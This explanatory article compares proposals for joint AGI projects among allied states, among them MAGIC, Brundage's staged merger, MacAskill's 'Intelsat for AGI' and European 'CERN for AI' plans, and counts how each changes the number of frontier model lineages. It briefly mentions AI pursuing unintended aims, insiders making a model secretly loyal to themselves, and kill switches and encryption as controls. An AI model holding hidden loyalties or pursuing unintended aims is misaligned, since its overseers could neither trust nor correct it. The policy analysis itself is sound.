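# Multinational joint AGI projects among allied states

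## What a joint project is and how it changes the number of AI lineages

A multinational joint AGI project is an effort in which several states share the funding and control of AI development, or of the computers it needs. Today the strongest AI comes from competing private companies. A number of researchers, policy groups and governments would like allied states to pool money, chips and researchers instead, but their plans differ greatly in how they would change the number of developers. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that seven states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026, leaves other developers in place, so a laboratory of this type would add one more developer of the most advanced systems if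 it ever caught up with the leaders.

### AGI, weights, lineage and frontier

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a detailed plan for such a project, also requires the AI to do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The note reserves the term "international AGI project" for one that several governments both sponsor and meaningfully oversee. "Joint project" is broader and also covers shared computing centres that may never come near AGI.

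An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and gradually adjusts them until the model gets better at predicting text or completing tasks. Mistral Large 4, the newest large model from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion weights, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Some developers therefore keep them secret and let customers use the model only over the internet (a "closed" model). Others publish them for anyone to download (an "open-weight" model).

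A lineage is a series of models that one developer trains using shared data, methods, staff and often weights. The Claude models of the American company Anthropic are one lineage, and OpenAI's GPT models are another. Counting lineages makes more sense than counting models, because a flaw in one developer's data or training methods can appear in every model it releases. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released four models within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), but they all belong to one lineage.

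The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. It keeps advancing, which is a problem for any project that takes years to set up. A laboratory founded today to match the models of 2026 will be behind the frontier if it succeeds in 2029.

The number of lineages at the frontier matters because misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend) can arise separately in each one. The number also matters because, as Forethought argues, a monopoly on AGI could reduce racing and leave more time to manage misalignment. But with a single lineage, nobody would have an equally strong, independently trained model to check it against or fall back on. Whether fewer lineages are safer therefore depends on how likely each is to fail and how correlated their failures are.

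### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

The leading developers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine tests, Artificial Analysis placed Google's Gemini 4 Neon third in November with 61 points, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Chinese developers come next. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 46, while the leading model scored 58. Moonshot had not yet released its model's weights, and the best models available to download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research institute with its own capability index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have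 trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to match one closed American model, though not the best one. Mistral, Europe's main developer, is further behind, and its Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the current index. Independent tests in October found it to be the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026).

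So Europe has its own lineage, although it is behind the frontier. Maier notes that Mistral trained the model from scratch, on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Proposals to pool European efforts usually start from this combination of independence and lag.

### Four things states can share

In an **exclusive project**, the members forbid other development above some threshold and move all frontier work into one joint undertaking. They can set the threshold by capability or by the computing used in a training run. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) observes that proposals aimed at managing risk generally require all frontier development to happen inside the project. Existing companies lose the freedom to train frontier models on their own account, but they need not disappear. In Forethought's plan, the members ban outside frontier training runs and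 then hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development.

**A laboratory that competes with others.** The states set up a research institute, staff it, give it chips and have it train its own models, while other developers continue to train theirs. "CERN for AI" often means something like this, after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together, but different authors use the label for quite different institutions. The laboratory has no legal power over its rivals, but it can affect them indirectly because it hires from the same small pool of researchers and buys the same scarce chips. A government may also drop a national programme to fund it.

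In **computing centres open to many developers**, the states pay for buildings, chips and electricity, and companies or universities apply for computing time. The centre does not train models itself. A frontier training run needs a great many chips working together for a long time, so a centre that splits its chips among hundreds of small users may help research and industry a lot without bringing any of those users to the frontier.

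A joint project could be a company formed from national firms. The usual comparison is Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments and manufacturers built up out of national companies. An AI version would merge developers from several countries, or put their model-building into a joint subsidiary, and would have to fund itself at least partly through sales. Forethought's note lists an "Airbus for AGI" among the threats that other democracies could make to bring the United States into a joint project. If the threat works, an exclusive joint project replaces the rival lineage.

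Real plans mix these types. The Forethought plan is exclusive, but it relies on private contractors and spreads its data centres across the member states, with half in the United States. It is therefore better to judge a plan's effect on the number of lineages by asking which developers would stop training separately and whether the project itself would reach the frontier, rather than by relying on its label.

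### The counting rule

Those two questions give a simple formula:

N' = N − a + j

N is the number of frontier lineages expected without the project, and a is the number of those that stop separate training because of it. The last term, j, is 1 if the project itself reaches the frontier with independently trained models and 0 if not. N' is the resulting number of frontier lineages.

N is a forecast for when the project would deliver, so it is uncertain even before accounting for the project's effects. Even today's figure depends on which developers one counts. It is three by the overall index, but Artificial Analysis found in October that no model led on all nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of the coding tests, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full came first on one of the knowledge-work tests. Counting their developers as well gives five, which is also a convenient number for working through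 the cases.

| Project, with N = 5 | a | j | N' |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exclusive project that everyone obeys | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A new laboratory that reaches the frontier | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| A new laboratory that falls short | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A merger of two developers that would both have reached the frontier | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A merger of two that would not have reached it, where the merged company does | 0 | 1 | 6 |

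The count of 1 for the exclusive project assumes that everyone obeys the ban. If the ban binds only three of the five developers, the count is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. Which states sign the treaty matters more than how many sign. Today's three leading developers are all American, so a ban among allied states that the United States did not join would stop none of them.

Hiring an existing company does not upset the arithmetic. Suppose an exclusive project gives all the work to one of the five, which simply continues its old line of models. Then four developers have stopped and the project has brought nothing new, so a is 4, j is 0, and the answer is again 1. (If the project hired two companies and let them train separately, two lineages would survive inside a single institution. The wording of the contracts could decide this.)

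If a developer that would have reached the frontier merges with one that would not have, the count stays at five. If both would have reached it separately but the merged project fails to, the count falls to three. A shared computing centre trains no models, so by itself it does not change the count. j becomes 1 only if a tenant that could not have reached the frontier elsewhere does so on the centre's chips.

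The formula does not account for the possibility that a project may provoke an outsider. Forethought concedes that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a United Nations project, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. If a state outside the coalition responded by pushing to the frontier a lineage that would otherwise have stayed behind, the true count would be one higher than N'.

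### Expected change

Nobody knows in advance whether a project will work, so the useful quantity is an average over the possible outcomes. The change in any single outcome is j − a. The expected change is therefore

P(j = 1) − E[a]

that is, the probability that the project reaches the frontier minus the expected number of lineages that it stops. This holds even if the two are connected, as they would be if developers gave up only once the project looked like succeeding.

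Two examples with invented figures illustrate the calculation. Suppose a new laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the frontier and a 10 per cent chance of drawing away so many researchers that one existing developer drops out. The expected change is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of a tenth of a lineage. Now suppose an exclusive project has a 90 per cent chance of coming to nothing and a 10 per cent chance of taking full effect, with all five developers obeying and the project at the frontier. Then P(j = 1) is 0.1 and E[a] is 0.5, so the expected change is −0.4. The exclusive project is half as likely to succeed as the laboratory, but it changes the expected count by four times as much, in the opposite direction, because it would absorb all five developers if it succeeded.

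### Why a borrowed model adds nothing

The condition that the project's models be independently trained rules out licensing a frontier model from an existing developer, or downloading open weights, and offering the result under the project's own name, which could be done within months. Licensing creates no new lineage because the weights are the same. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a bit further on extra data, does change the weights. The project may teach the model Finnish law or hospital procedure, and change its manner so much that users would take it for a different system. But the model still starts with whatever the other developer's training put there, including any unintended aim that nobody has found. Further training might or might not remove such an aim, and a project that does not know the aim is there has no good way to tell which has happened. The fine-tuned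 model therefore belongs to the lineage it came from when counting separate chances of misalignment.

Independence is a matter of degree, because developers train on much of the same public text, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. A model trained from scratch on the outputs of another developer's model is a hard case, since its weights are new but much of what it learned came from the other model. The working test is whether the project trained its own weights from the beginning, on data and by methods that it chose. Mistral Large 4 would pass, so a European project built on Mistral's work could add a lineage to the frontier if it had the means to get there. A project built on downloaded Chinese or American weights could not add one, however well its model scored.

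### Pooling weak developers

A merger always reduces the number of developers, but its effect on the number at the frontier depends on how likely each developer was to get there alone. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two developers' separate chances of reaching the frontier, and let p be the merged company's chance. The merger removes q₁ + q₂ frontier lineages in expectation and adds p, so the expected change is p − (q₁ + q₂). Merging therefore raises the expected number of frontier lineages only if the merged company's chance exceeds the sum of the two separate chances.

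A joint project raises the expected number of AI lineages only if its chance of success is greater than the sum of the developers' separate chances. This is easy for weak developers. Two companies with a 5 per cent chance each might have a 20 per cent chance together if neither could afford a large enough training run alone, and the expected number of lineages would then rise by 0.1. It is harder for strong developers, and impossible once their separate chances add up to 100 per cent. Two companies with a 60 per cent chance each would need a joint chance of more than 120 per cent.

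A joint project can therefore reduce the number of AI developers while increasing the number of frontier lineages. Suppose seven states each have a national developer too small to reach the frontier, and they merge all seven into one company. If the new company reaches the frontier, the world has six fewer AI developers and one more frontier lineage. If it doesn't, the world still has six fewer developers, but the number of frontier lineages hasn't changed.

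## Proposals for one project that replaces all others

Merging weak developers can create another frontier developer. Other proposals would merge today's leading developers into one project that others would either be forbidden to compete with or be unable to catch. These proposals differ most in what would make the existing companies stop their separate work.

### MAGIC: a worldwide ban with one exemption

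*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium on such development by everyone else. It argues that audits of finished models, which many plans for regulating AI rely on, come too late because a system can gain dangerous abilities while it is still training, so somebody would have to supervise the training and be able to abort it.

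The moratorium would cover training runs that use more than a set total of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 20 times MAGIC's limit. There could also be two limits, with compulsory monitoring and audits above the lower one and a ban above the higher. The limits would have to come down over time because better algorithms get more out of each operation.

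Each signatory state would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to refuse any run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. This works less well for Google, which is its own cloud provider and would be reporting on itself. Signatories would verify one another's enforcement, possibly by inspecting data centres. They would also keep a directory of AI chips, and refuse chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that cheat or stay out.

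After the companies stopped, MAGIC would first try to build systems about as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and would move on to stronger ones only if that worked. If there were five frontier developers at the start, the number training new frontier models would fall from five to zero. It would rise to one if MAGIC proved its systems safe, which might take many years or never happen.

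The facility would be cut off from the internet, and staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring" and work in separate compartments. They would risk prison for leaking secrets and could not do similar work elsewhere after leaving. Singapore is one suggested location because it has good relations with both the United States and China. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. If those laboratories trained their own models from scratch, several separate model lineages could exist within the monopoly.

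All signatories would share the benefits, but only a small, vetted group would see the research. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing their results with another country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would have to agree on how to divide the profits.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether their proposal is politically feasible and which laws it would require. They sketch only a starting point, in which the United States and a few other countries impose national moratoria that later grow into a treaty. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, also pair MAGIC with a global cap on training compute, and say the cap would let MAGIC's researchers work without being drawn into a race. The ban therefore has to come before the project is useful, and the US government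 would have to halt its own leading companies before it saw any benefit.

### Brundage's merger by stages

*My recent lecture at Berkeley*, by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI" that would start as a small coalition of companies and countries and gradually grow into the leading AI developer. Nobody would have to stop their own AI work on the first day. The project would be civilian, perhaps spread over several sites, and would pool the least sensitive work first.

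The members begin by designing secure chips and data centres together. They aim to protect model weights at the highest of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. They might build the data centres as a joint venture, sharing guards and a government power supply while each company keeps its own chips. Then they pool safety research, including by attacking one another's models to find faults and agreeing on a common policy for when it is safe to train a stronger model.

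They wait until after that to combine computing power, engineers and algorithmic secrets, and to pick one system or a few to scale "well beyond human levels of intelligence". Finally, they distribute the results through remote access to the strongest model and weaker copies that people can run elsewhere.

The number of model lineages stays the same during the work on security and safety, because each company keeps training its own models. It falls when the members choose which systems to scale up. If all five frontier developers have joined, choosing one system reduces the number from five to one, and choosing two reduces it to two.

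Brundage's merger would begin without legal backing, through small reciprocal steps. One company would contribute 1 per cent of its computing, a second would do the same, the first would go to 3 per cent, and so on. Members could also sign promises that bind them only once enough others have signed. This is a sensible way to build trust over chips and security. It helps less with persuading companies to give up their own models, which is the step that reduces the number of projects, because a company can't do that gradually.

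Brundage thinks that joining could protect AI companies from being nationalised or regulated out of existence, and that it would bring them prestige. Chipmakers, energy suppliers and builders would win large orders. But he leaves open who would own and sell the project's models, which is surely the first thing a company would ask before giving up its main product. States would get access to advanced AI, a say in how the project is run and, if it went well, less reason to fear one another's military AI.

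Members would cheat mostly by running secret projects. A member with one could use its vote to hold back the joint project while its own caught up. To detect such projects, Brundage suggests looking for odd patterns in chip sales and for scientists who suddenly stop publishing, as well as using ordinary espionage. He also suggests trying to divide the algorithmic secrets among teams, so that a defector could take only some of them.

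He isn't sure it is the right plan overall. He has no settled answer on military uses, accepts that the project could turn into a huge and ineffective bureaucracy, and suspects that governments would have to grant an antitrust exemption.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026, Forethought published a plan by the philosopher William MacAskill that is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both buy in later, as could other economies and companies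 worth more than $1 trillion.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

A country gets a seat on the board if it has contributed more than 1 per cent of the investment. MacAskill expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A seat on a project of that size would cost over $10 billion. The eight smaller founders would pay about $19 billion each on average, but if their shares were proportional to the size of their economies, New Zealand might well pay too little to get a seat.

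Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, what principles to train into the AI and when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The founders' agreement matters because equity held by companies carries no votes. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent, the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to reach two-thirds without any ally. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits the requirement for the founders' agreement, and the allies would be wise to ask for it to be restored.

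Under the treaty, members would not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, unless the project approved the run and could verify that the model was not learning to meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill explains the second condition in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He thinks AI becomes most dangerous when it can do AI research by itself, because progress could then become too fast for anyone to respond. He would let companies keep building other AI, such as forecasting systems or tools for policy analysis.

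A training run of this size is so expensive that inspectors would need to watch only a handful of companies. They could test a model at intervals during training, or work inside the company, and whistleblowers might report what the inspectors missed. A company caught cheating could lose the right to train models, and its managers could go to jail.

This makes it hard to predict how far the number of lineages would fall. Several independent lineages might continue and remain excellent at most tasks, while only the project's lineage could help build its own successor. But the programming and reasoning skills that make a model useful to customers are also useful in AI research, so it would be difficult to separate permitted models from forbidden ones. MacAskill himself worries that outsiders could fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one.

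The project would fund the companies it hired to do training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise have managed. If technically feasible, it would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize them after AGI arrived. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept this. His fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. The encryption would also protect stored copies of the model better than a copy running in an American data centre, because a model needs usable weights while it is running.

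Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they had not trained AI above the limit without permission or attacked a member. Forethought's proposal would give them some of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would also be able to buy the best chips. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

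### If China or an American company stays out

MAGIC and MacAskill's plan would both let China join, and both would punish it for training frontier models outside the project, mainly by restricting its supply of chips. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can detect and deter countries that refuse to join. Brundage is less sure that this advantage will last, because China is building its own chip supply chain and could be much more competitive in several years. He still expects a large joint project to make better use of its computing power because it would draw on a bigger pool of talent.

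A country outside the project that got hold of enough chips might be ready for a frontier training run before the members had agreed on a response. China's models trail the leading ones by only about seven months, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a frontier data centre that took about four months to build.

If Congress turned the ban into law, an American company would have to obey whether or not it wanted to join, though it could fight the law in court. Under Brundage's plan it could decline to join, at least in the early years. Belfield proposes something in between, a partnership of the American government, its allies and the leading companies to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance. If a pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time only to the partnership. Private training would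 remain legal, but a company that stayed out would have older chips and would gradually fall behind the frontier. Belfield expects the frontier to go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He would not invite China, because of the risk of espionage.

Suppose that three of five frontier developers join the project. Of the other two, a Chinese developer is beyond the reach of the ban, and an American one has won an exemption in court. The merger cuts the number of developers from five to three, but the project may gain very little time. If it is seven months ahead of the Chinese developer and two months ahead of the American one, it can pause for only two months before the American developer overtakes it.

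Invented numbers can also illustrate the risk. Suppose each of five lineages has an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophic misalignment, and one failure is enough for disaster. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If three of them merge and use their extra resources to halve the joint project's risk to 5 per cent, while the two outsiders stay at 10 per cent each, the total falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9², or 23 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the outsiders, and if all five joined, the total would be 5 per cent. But if fear of the project led the outsiders to cut corners and their risk rose to 21 per cent each, the total would return to 41 per cent, the same as without the merger.

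### What a monopoly is supposed to buy

The basic argument for a single project is that it would ease the pressure to race. AI companies often say they would like to slow down and spend more on safety, but that rivals would overtake them if they did. Finke notes that a unified project could choose its own pace. Brundage adds that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one company today, and it may not be the one with the most capable model.

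MacAskill thinks time matters most late in AI development, once AI systems have begun to improve AI. A pause of even a few months at that point could be very valuable, because people would have capable AI to help them prevent misalignment. He is therefore willing to pay for larger training runs and accept AGI arriving sooner, in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project pause and resume development at will.

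There is also a political argument. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the first AGI rapidly improves itself. The project that built it could get so far ahead that it became, in effect, a world government, with its board deciding what the AI was for. MacAskill and his co-author Rose Hadshar would much rather have several democracies on that board than one, since the others could resist if one government turned authoritarian. That seems right, but it is an argument for joint control rather than for a single project, since several governments could also jointly control two or three separate developers.

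### The objections

One objection is that a single lineage leaves no fallback. If a sound AI can contain a faulty one, the same invented 10 per cent chance of misalignment favours several lineages over one, because all of them would have to fail before the danger went unchecked. The chance of that is 10 per cent with one lineage and 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, with five independent ones. The real benefit would be far smaller, because real lineages are only partly independent. Whether one project is safer than five still depends heavily on whether good AI can stop bad AI, which nobody knows.

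Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that insiders at a sole project could more easily make an AI secretly loyal to themselves without competitors who have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The effect on the risk of weight theft is unclear, since one project would be easier to guard but more tempting to attack. China might respond by pooling its own developers and speeding up. Hadshar and Davidson stress that they are very uncertain, but their best guess is that centralising Western development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

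Brundage replies that centralizing capabilities need not centralize power. CERN keeps its machines in one place, while many countries have a say in how scientists use them. For AI, he suggests seeking public input on how much risk is acceptable, requiring wider approval for the most serious decisions, and perhaps choosing some decision-makers by lot. Hadshar and Davidson had asked what would stop a project from ignoring such rules once it was powerful enough. MacAskill's kill switches come closest to an answer because they don't depend on the project's goodwill, but they are also the part of his plan that the United States is least likely to accept.

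A second objection comes from people who want the ban to cover the project too. They argue that training is limited because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an international laboratory knows no more about this than OpenAI does. Guards and an isolated network would not make a dangerous training run safe, and if runs above the limit are safe, there is no good reason to forbid them to everybody else. Under the MAGIC proposal, the laboratory would not go beyond existing capabilities until it had proved its systems safe, which is a much stricter rule than any company follows. But the laboratory would judge that proof itself, and it would have an interest in accepting it because its whole purpose is to build advanced AI.

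*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with a halt that would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. According to Finke, one of the paper's conditions for ending the halt is a cautious, globally monitored project. That order seems safer than MAGIC's, where the exempt laboratory exists from the beginning.

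The hardest question may be why the United States would share anything. One reason Belfield gives is cost, since allies could help raise the hundreds of billions of dollars needed. Allies also control essential parts of the chip supply, including the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC. Their involvement would make the project look less threatening to other countries, because they would be unlikely to agree to a surprise attack. However, Washington would have to share benefits, consult its allies and trust their security. Belfield thinks it would probably consult them but keep the final decision for itself. He compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria and ranks the allied one best on five, second on security and last on feasibility.

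Events in 2026 gave allies a reason to worry about depending on goodwill. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, recall that on 2 June Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing a model with frontier cybersecurity abilities. Europe then lost access. A treaty would be firmer than a company's programme, but it would still have to hold when the leading country had the most to gain by breaking it.

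MacAskill proposes modest terms, under which the United States would control nearly everything from day to day and its allies would have real influence over only a few decisions. He also lists threats the allies could make, such as withholding chipmaking machines or banning their citizens from American AI projects. These threats are plausible only if leaders believe that superintelligence is close, and he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable in scale to electricity or the internet. In that case, the main attraction of a joint project would be sharing the cost, and the project would be less likely to happen.

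MacAskill has also become more hesitant about whether one project should replace all others. Since first writing the plan, he has come to expect a somewhat milder acceleration once AI can improve its own software, and he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a single project.

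## Proposals for a joint laboratory beside the existing ones

Allied states can also build a joint laboratory without closing the existing ones. This requires neither a worldwide ban nor the agreement of companies such as Google, so it is much easier to start than an exclusive project. The new laboratory then has to catch up with companies that already have the chips, the staff and several generations of models. European proposals of this kind are mostly called "CERN for AI". They differ on who should pay, whether the work should be done in one place, and how soon the laboratory should train frontier models.

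### How "CERN for AI" became European policy

The idea began among academics. In June 2018 *A European Vision for AI*, by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, called for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE). It would consist of a network of existing research centres and a new central facility, the Hub, with "Google-scale" infrastructure, according to *Scientists from all across Europe meet to strengthen Europe’s global position* by DFKI, the German research centre where Philipp Slusallek worked. Scientists from all the partner laboratories would spend periods at the Hub. Holger Hoos told Times Higher Education that it could host up to 800 researchers, though others in the field preferred a more distributed network. By March 2019 the confederation had more than 250 member groups and institutes, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Major steps towards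 realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI* (2019).

In 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a publicly funded institute to help academic scientists use AI. That July, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". She did not say whether it would train models. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, criticized earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia. They wanted an institute that could produce some of the best models in the world.

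### The Centre for Future Generations' design

Max Reddel and Bálint Pataki work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that published a costed plan in September 2024. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, with itemised costs totalling €31.5 billion.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200s at €65,000 each | €13bn |
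| Connections between chips | 28% and 15% on top of the chip price | €5bn |
| Buildings and cooling | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.5bn |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5bn |
| Electricity | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | €1.5bn |
| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | €1bn |

The total survives a check, although two of the items do not. On the stated assumptions the electricity would cost about €0.9 billion and the connections about €5.6 billion, and the two errors cancel out. (The Centre for Future Generations' online summary gives a flat €35 billion.)

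Each GB200 contains two AI chips, so the laboratory would have 400,000. Juijn and colleagues want them on at most five sites, because chips in a large training run exchange data constantly and long distances slow that exchange. One site with a fifth of the chips would have been enough for the models leading companies were developing in 2024. At the time, the budget for a single supercomputer in EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, could cover about 5,000 chips. The order was meant to make Europe competitive by 2026, so reviving the plan today would require a new cost estimate.

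The researchers would work together in one city, even if the computers were elsewhere. A respected chief scientist would attract researchers. The head of infrastructure would probably have to come from a large technology company, since few people in the public sector have built anything similar. A third leader would deal with governments.

Security would have two tiers, based on the five RAND levels that Brundage also uses. Most research would stay fairly open, at levels 1 and 2. Dangerous models and sensitive work on cyber defence would be held at levels 3 and 4, which should stop criminal gangs and most ordinary operations by the best-equipped state hackers. Juijn and colleagues would consider level 5, which Brundage chooses, only later, as the models became more valuable.

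Members would hold shares, on terms that favoured smaller countries but still gave larger ones a reason to invest more. The laboratory would sell access to its closed models and license other models, and it could put the income into research or return it to taxpayers. If the research failed, the laboratory could rent out its chips. Governments might borrow the initial money jointly, as EU countries did during the pandemic, or combine national contributions with company investment.

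Juijn and colleagues advise the joint laboratory against trying to beat the American companies with those companies' own methods. They would divide its computing power among three to ten research programmes, each pursuing a neglected route to trustworthy AI, and have it train large models partly for income and experience. They say it should mostly build on open-weight models if these keep up with the frontier, but develop closed models itself if governments restrict open ones because they have become dangerous. A laboratory that mostly built on open-weight models could do valuable safety research but would not add a new model lineage.

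### Programme directors and in-house teams

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025, describes how the institution would work. The proposed design borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. ARPA-style agencies hire programme directors, give them money and a deadline, and let them decide whom to fund.

A prospective director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before experts. An approved programme would run for five to seven years. Some directors would fund teams at universities and companies across Europe, while others would run in-house teams, which suit secret work and jobs that need the same people for years, such as building large models. If only a tenth of the programmes succeeded, they could justify the whole effort. At least a quarter of the computing and staff budget would go to basic research,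 to keep quick commercial projects from displacing it.

Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the board and set strategy with advice from two expert panels, but would have little say in daily work. Companies could advise but would have no control. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members alongside EU and associated countries. Members could keep funding national laboratories, since the plan does not commit them to closing any.

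A drug maker might take part by paying for a programme in return for some of the intellectual property, and a software company might license a model and run it for customers. Frontier developers would gain little from helping a competitor, and the plan does not depend on any of them joining.

The Centre for Future Generations wants an institution that could "one day" push forward the most advanced systems. Under the counting rule, a is therefore 0, and j is 0 in the early years and perhaps 1 later. The think tank's *AI preparedness* calls more directly for enough computing power to train "sovereign models" at frontier scale.

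### A research centre under a treaty

In February 2025 von der Leyen said in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", and the Commission announced new funding for AI infrastructure. Reddel called the amount "very promising" in Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), but asked where the facilities would be and how the Commission planned to run them. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, said that Europe had not created CERN simply to pool resources.

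A year later, two of CLAIRE's founders, Hoos and Irgens, were much blunter. In a viewpoint publicised in February 2026 by CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, they accused the Commission of "playing with words" by comparing its AI gigafactories and a set of research grants to CERN. The complaint is fair, because the gigafactories are computing centres, and neither they nor the grants create a laboratory with its own scientists and a common research programme.

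Their alternative is a single research centre, established by treaty and funded entirely by governments. Each member would appoint one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body. Neither industry, the Commission nor any one country would control the centre. The treaty would guarantee funding for much longer than an ordinary budget does. Researchers would come from all over Europe, stay for a while and return to their universities or companies with what they had learned.

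This proposal differs from the Centre for Future Generations' plan on nearly every point of organisation. The think tank would invite private money, put only politicians on the board and fund much of the research at other institutions. It also rejects a treaty organisation because setting one up could take years. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that the EU can create under its existing treaties.

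National work would clearly continue under Hoos and Irgens' plan, since visiting researchers need somewhere to return to. Companies would benefit from the science without owning any of the centre. So a is 0. The value of j is harder to assign, because they speak of restoring Europe's "technological sovereignty" but do not say whether this means a frontier model. If the centre only did research, however excellent, j would be 0.

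### The 2025 Blueprint

Hoos also signed *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which has a more specific technical aim. It proposes a partnership that would reach the frontier of AI and then keep up with it. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern AI research.

The members would be "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. The Blueprint contrasts these countries with the United States and China but names no founding members. Its authors work in places as far apart as Canada, South Korea and several European states. Some countries could found the partnership, and others could join only as research partners.

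The plan is meant to address two dangers, that countries relying on American or Chinese models may lose access to them or have to accept worse terms, and that countries avoiding them may fall behind in their economy and defence. Abecassis and colleagues do not think open-weight models solve the problem, because licences can restrict their use and governments may stop the release of the strongest ones. They also reject national champions, which they expect to duplicate one another's spending and remain behind the frontier.

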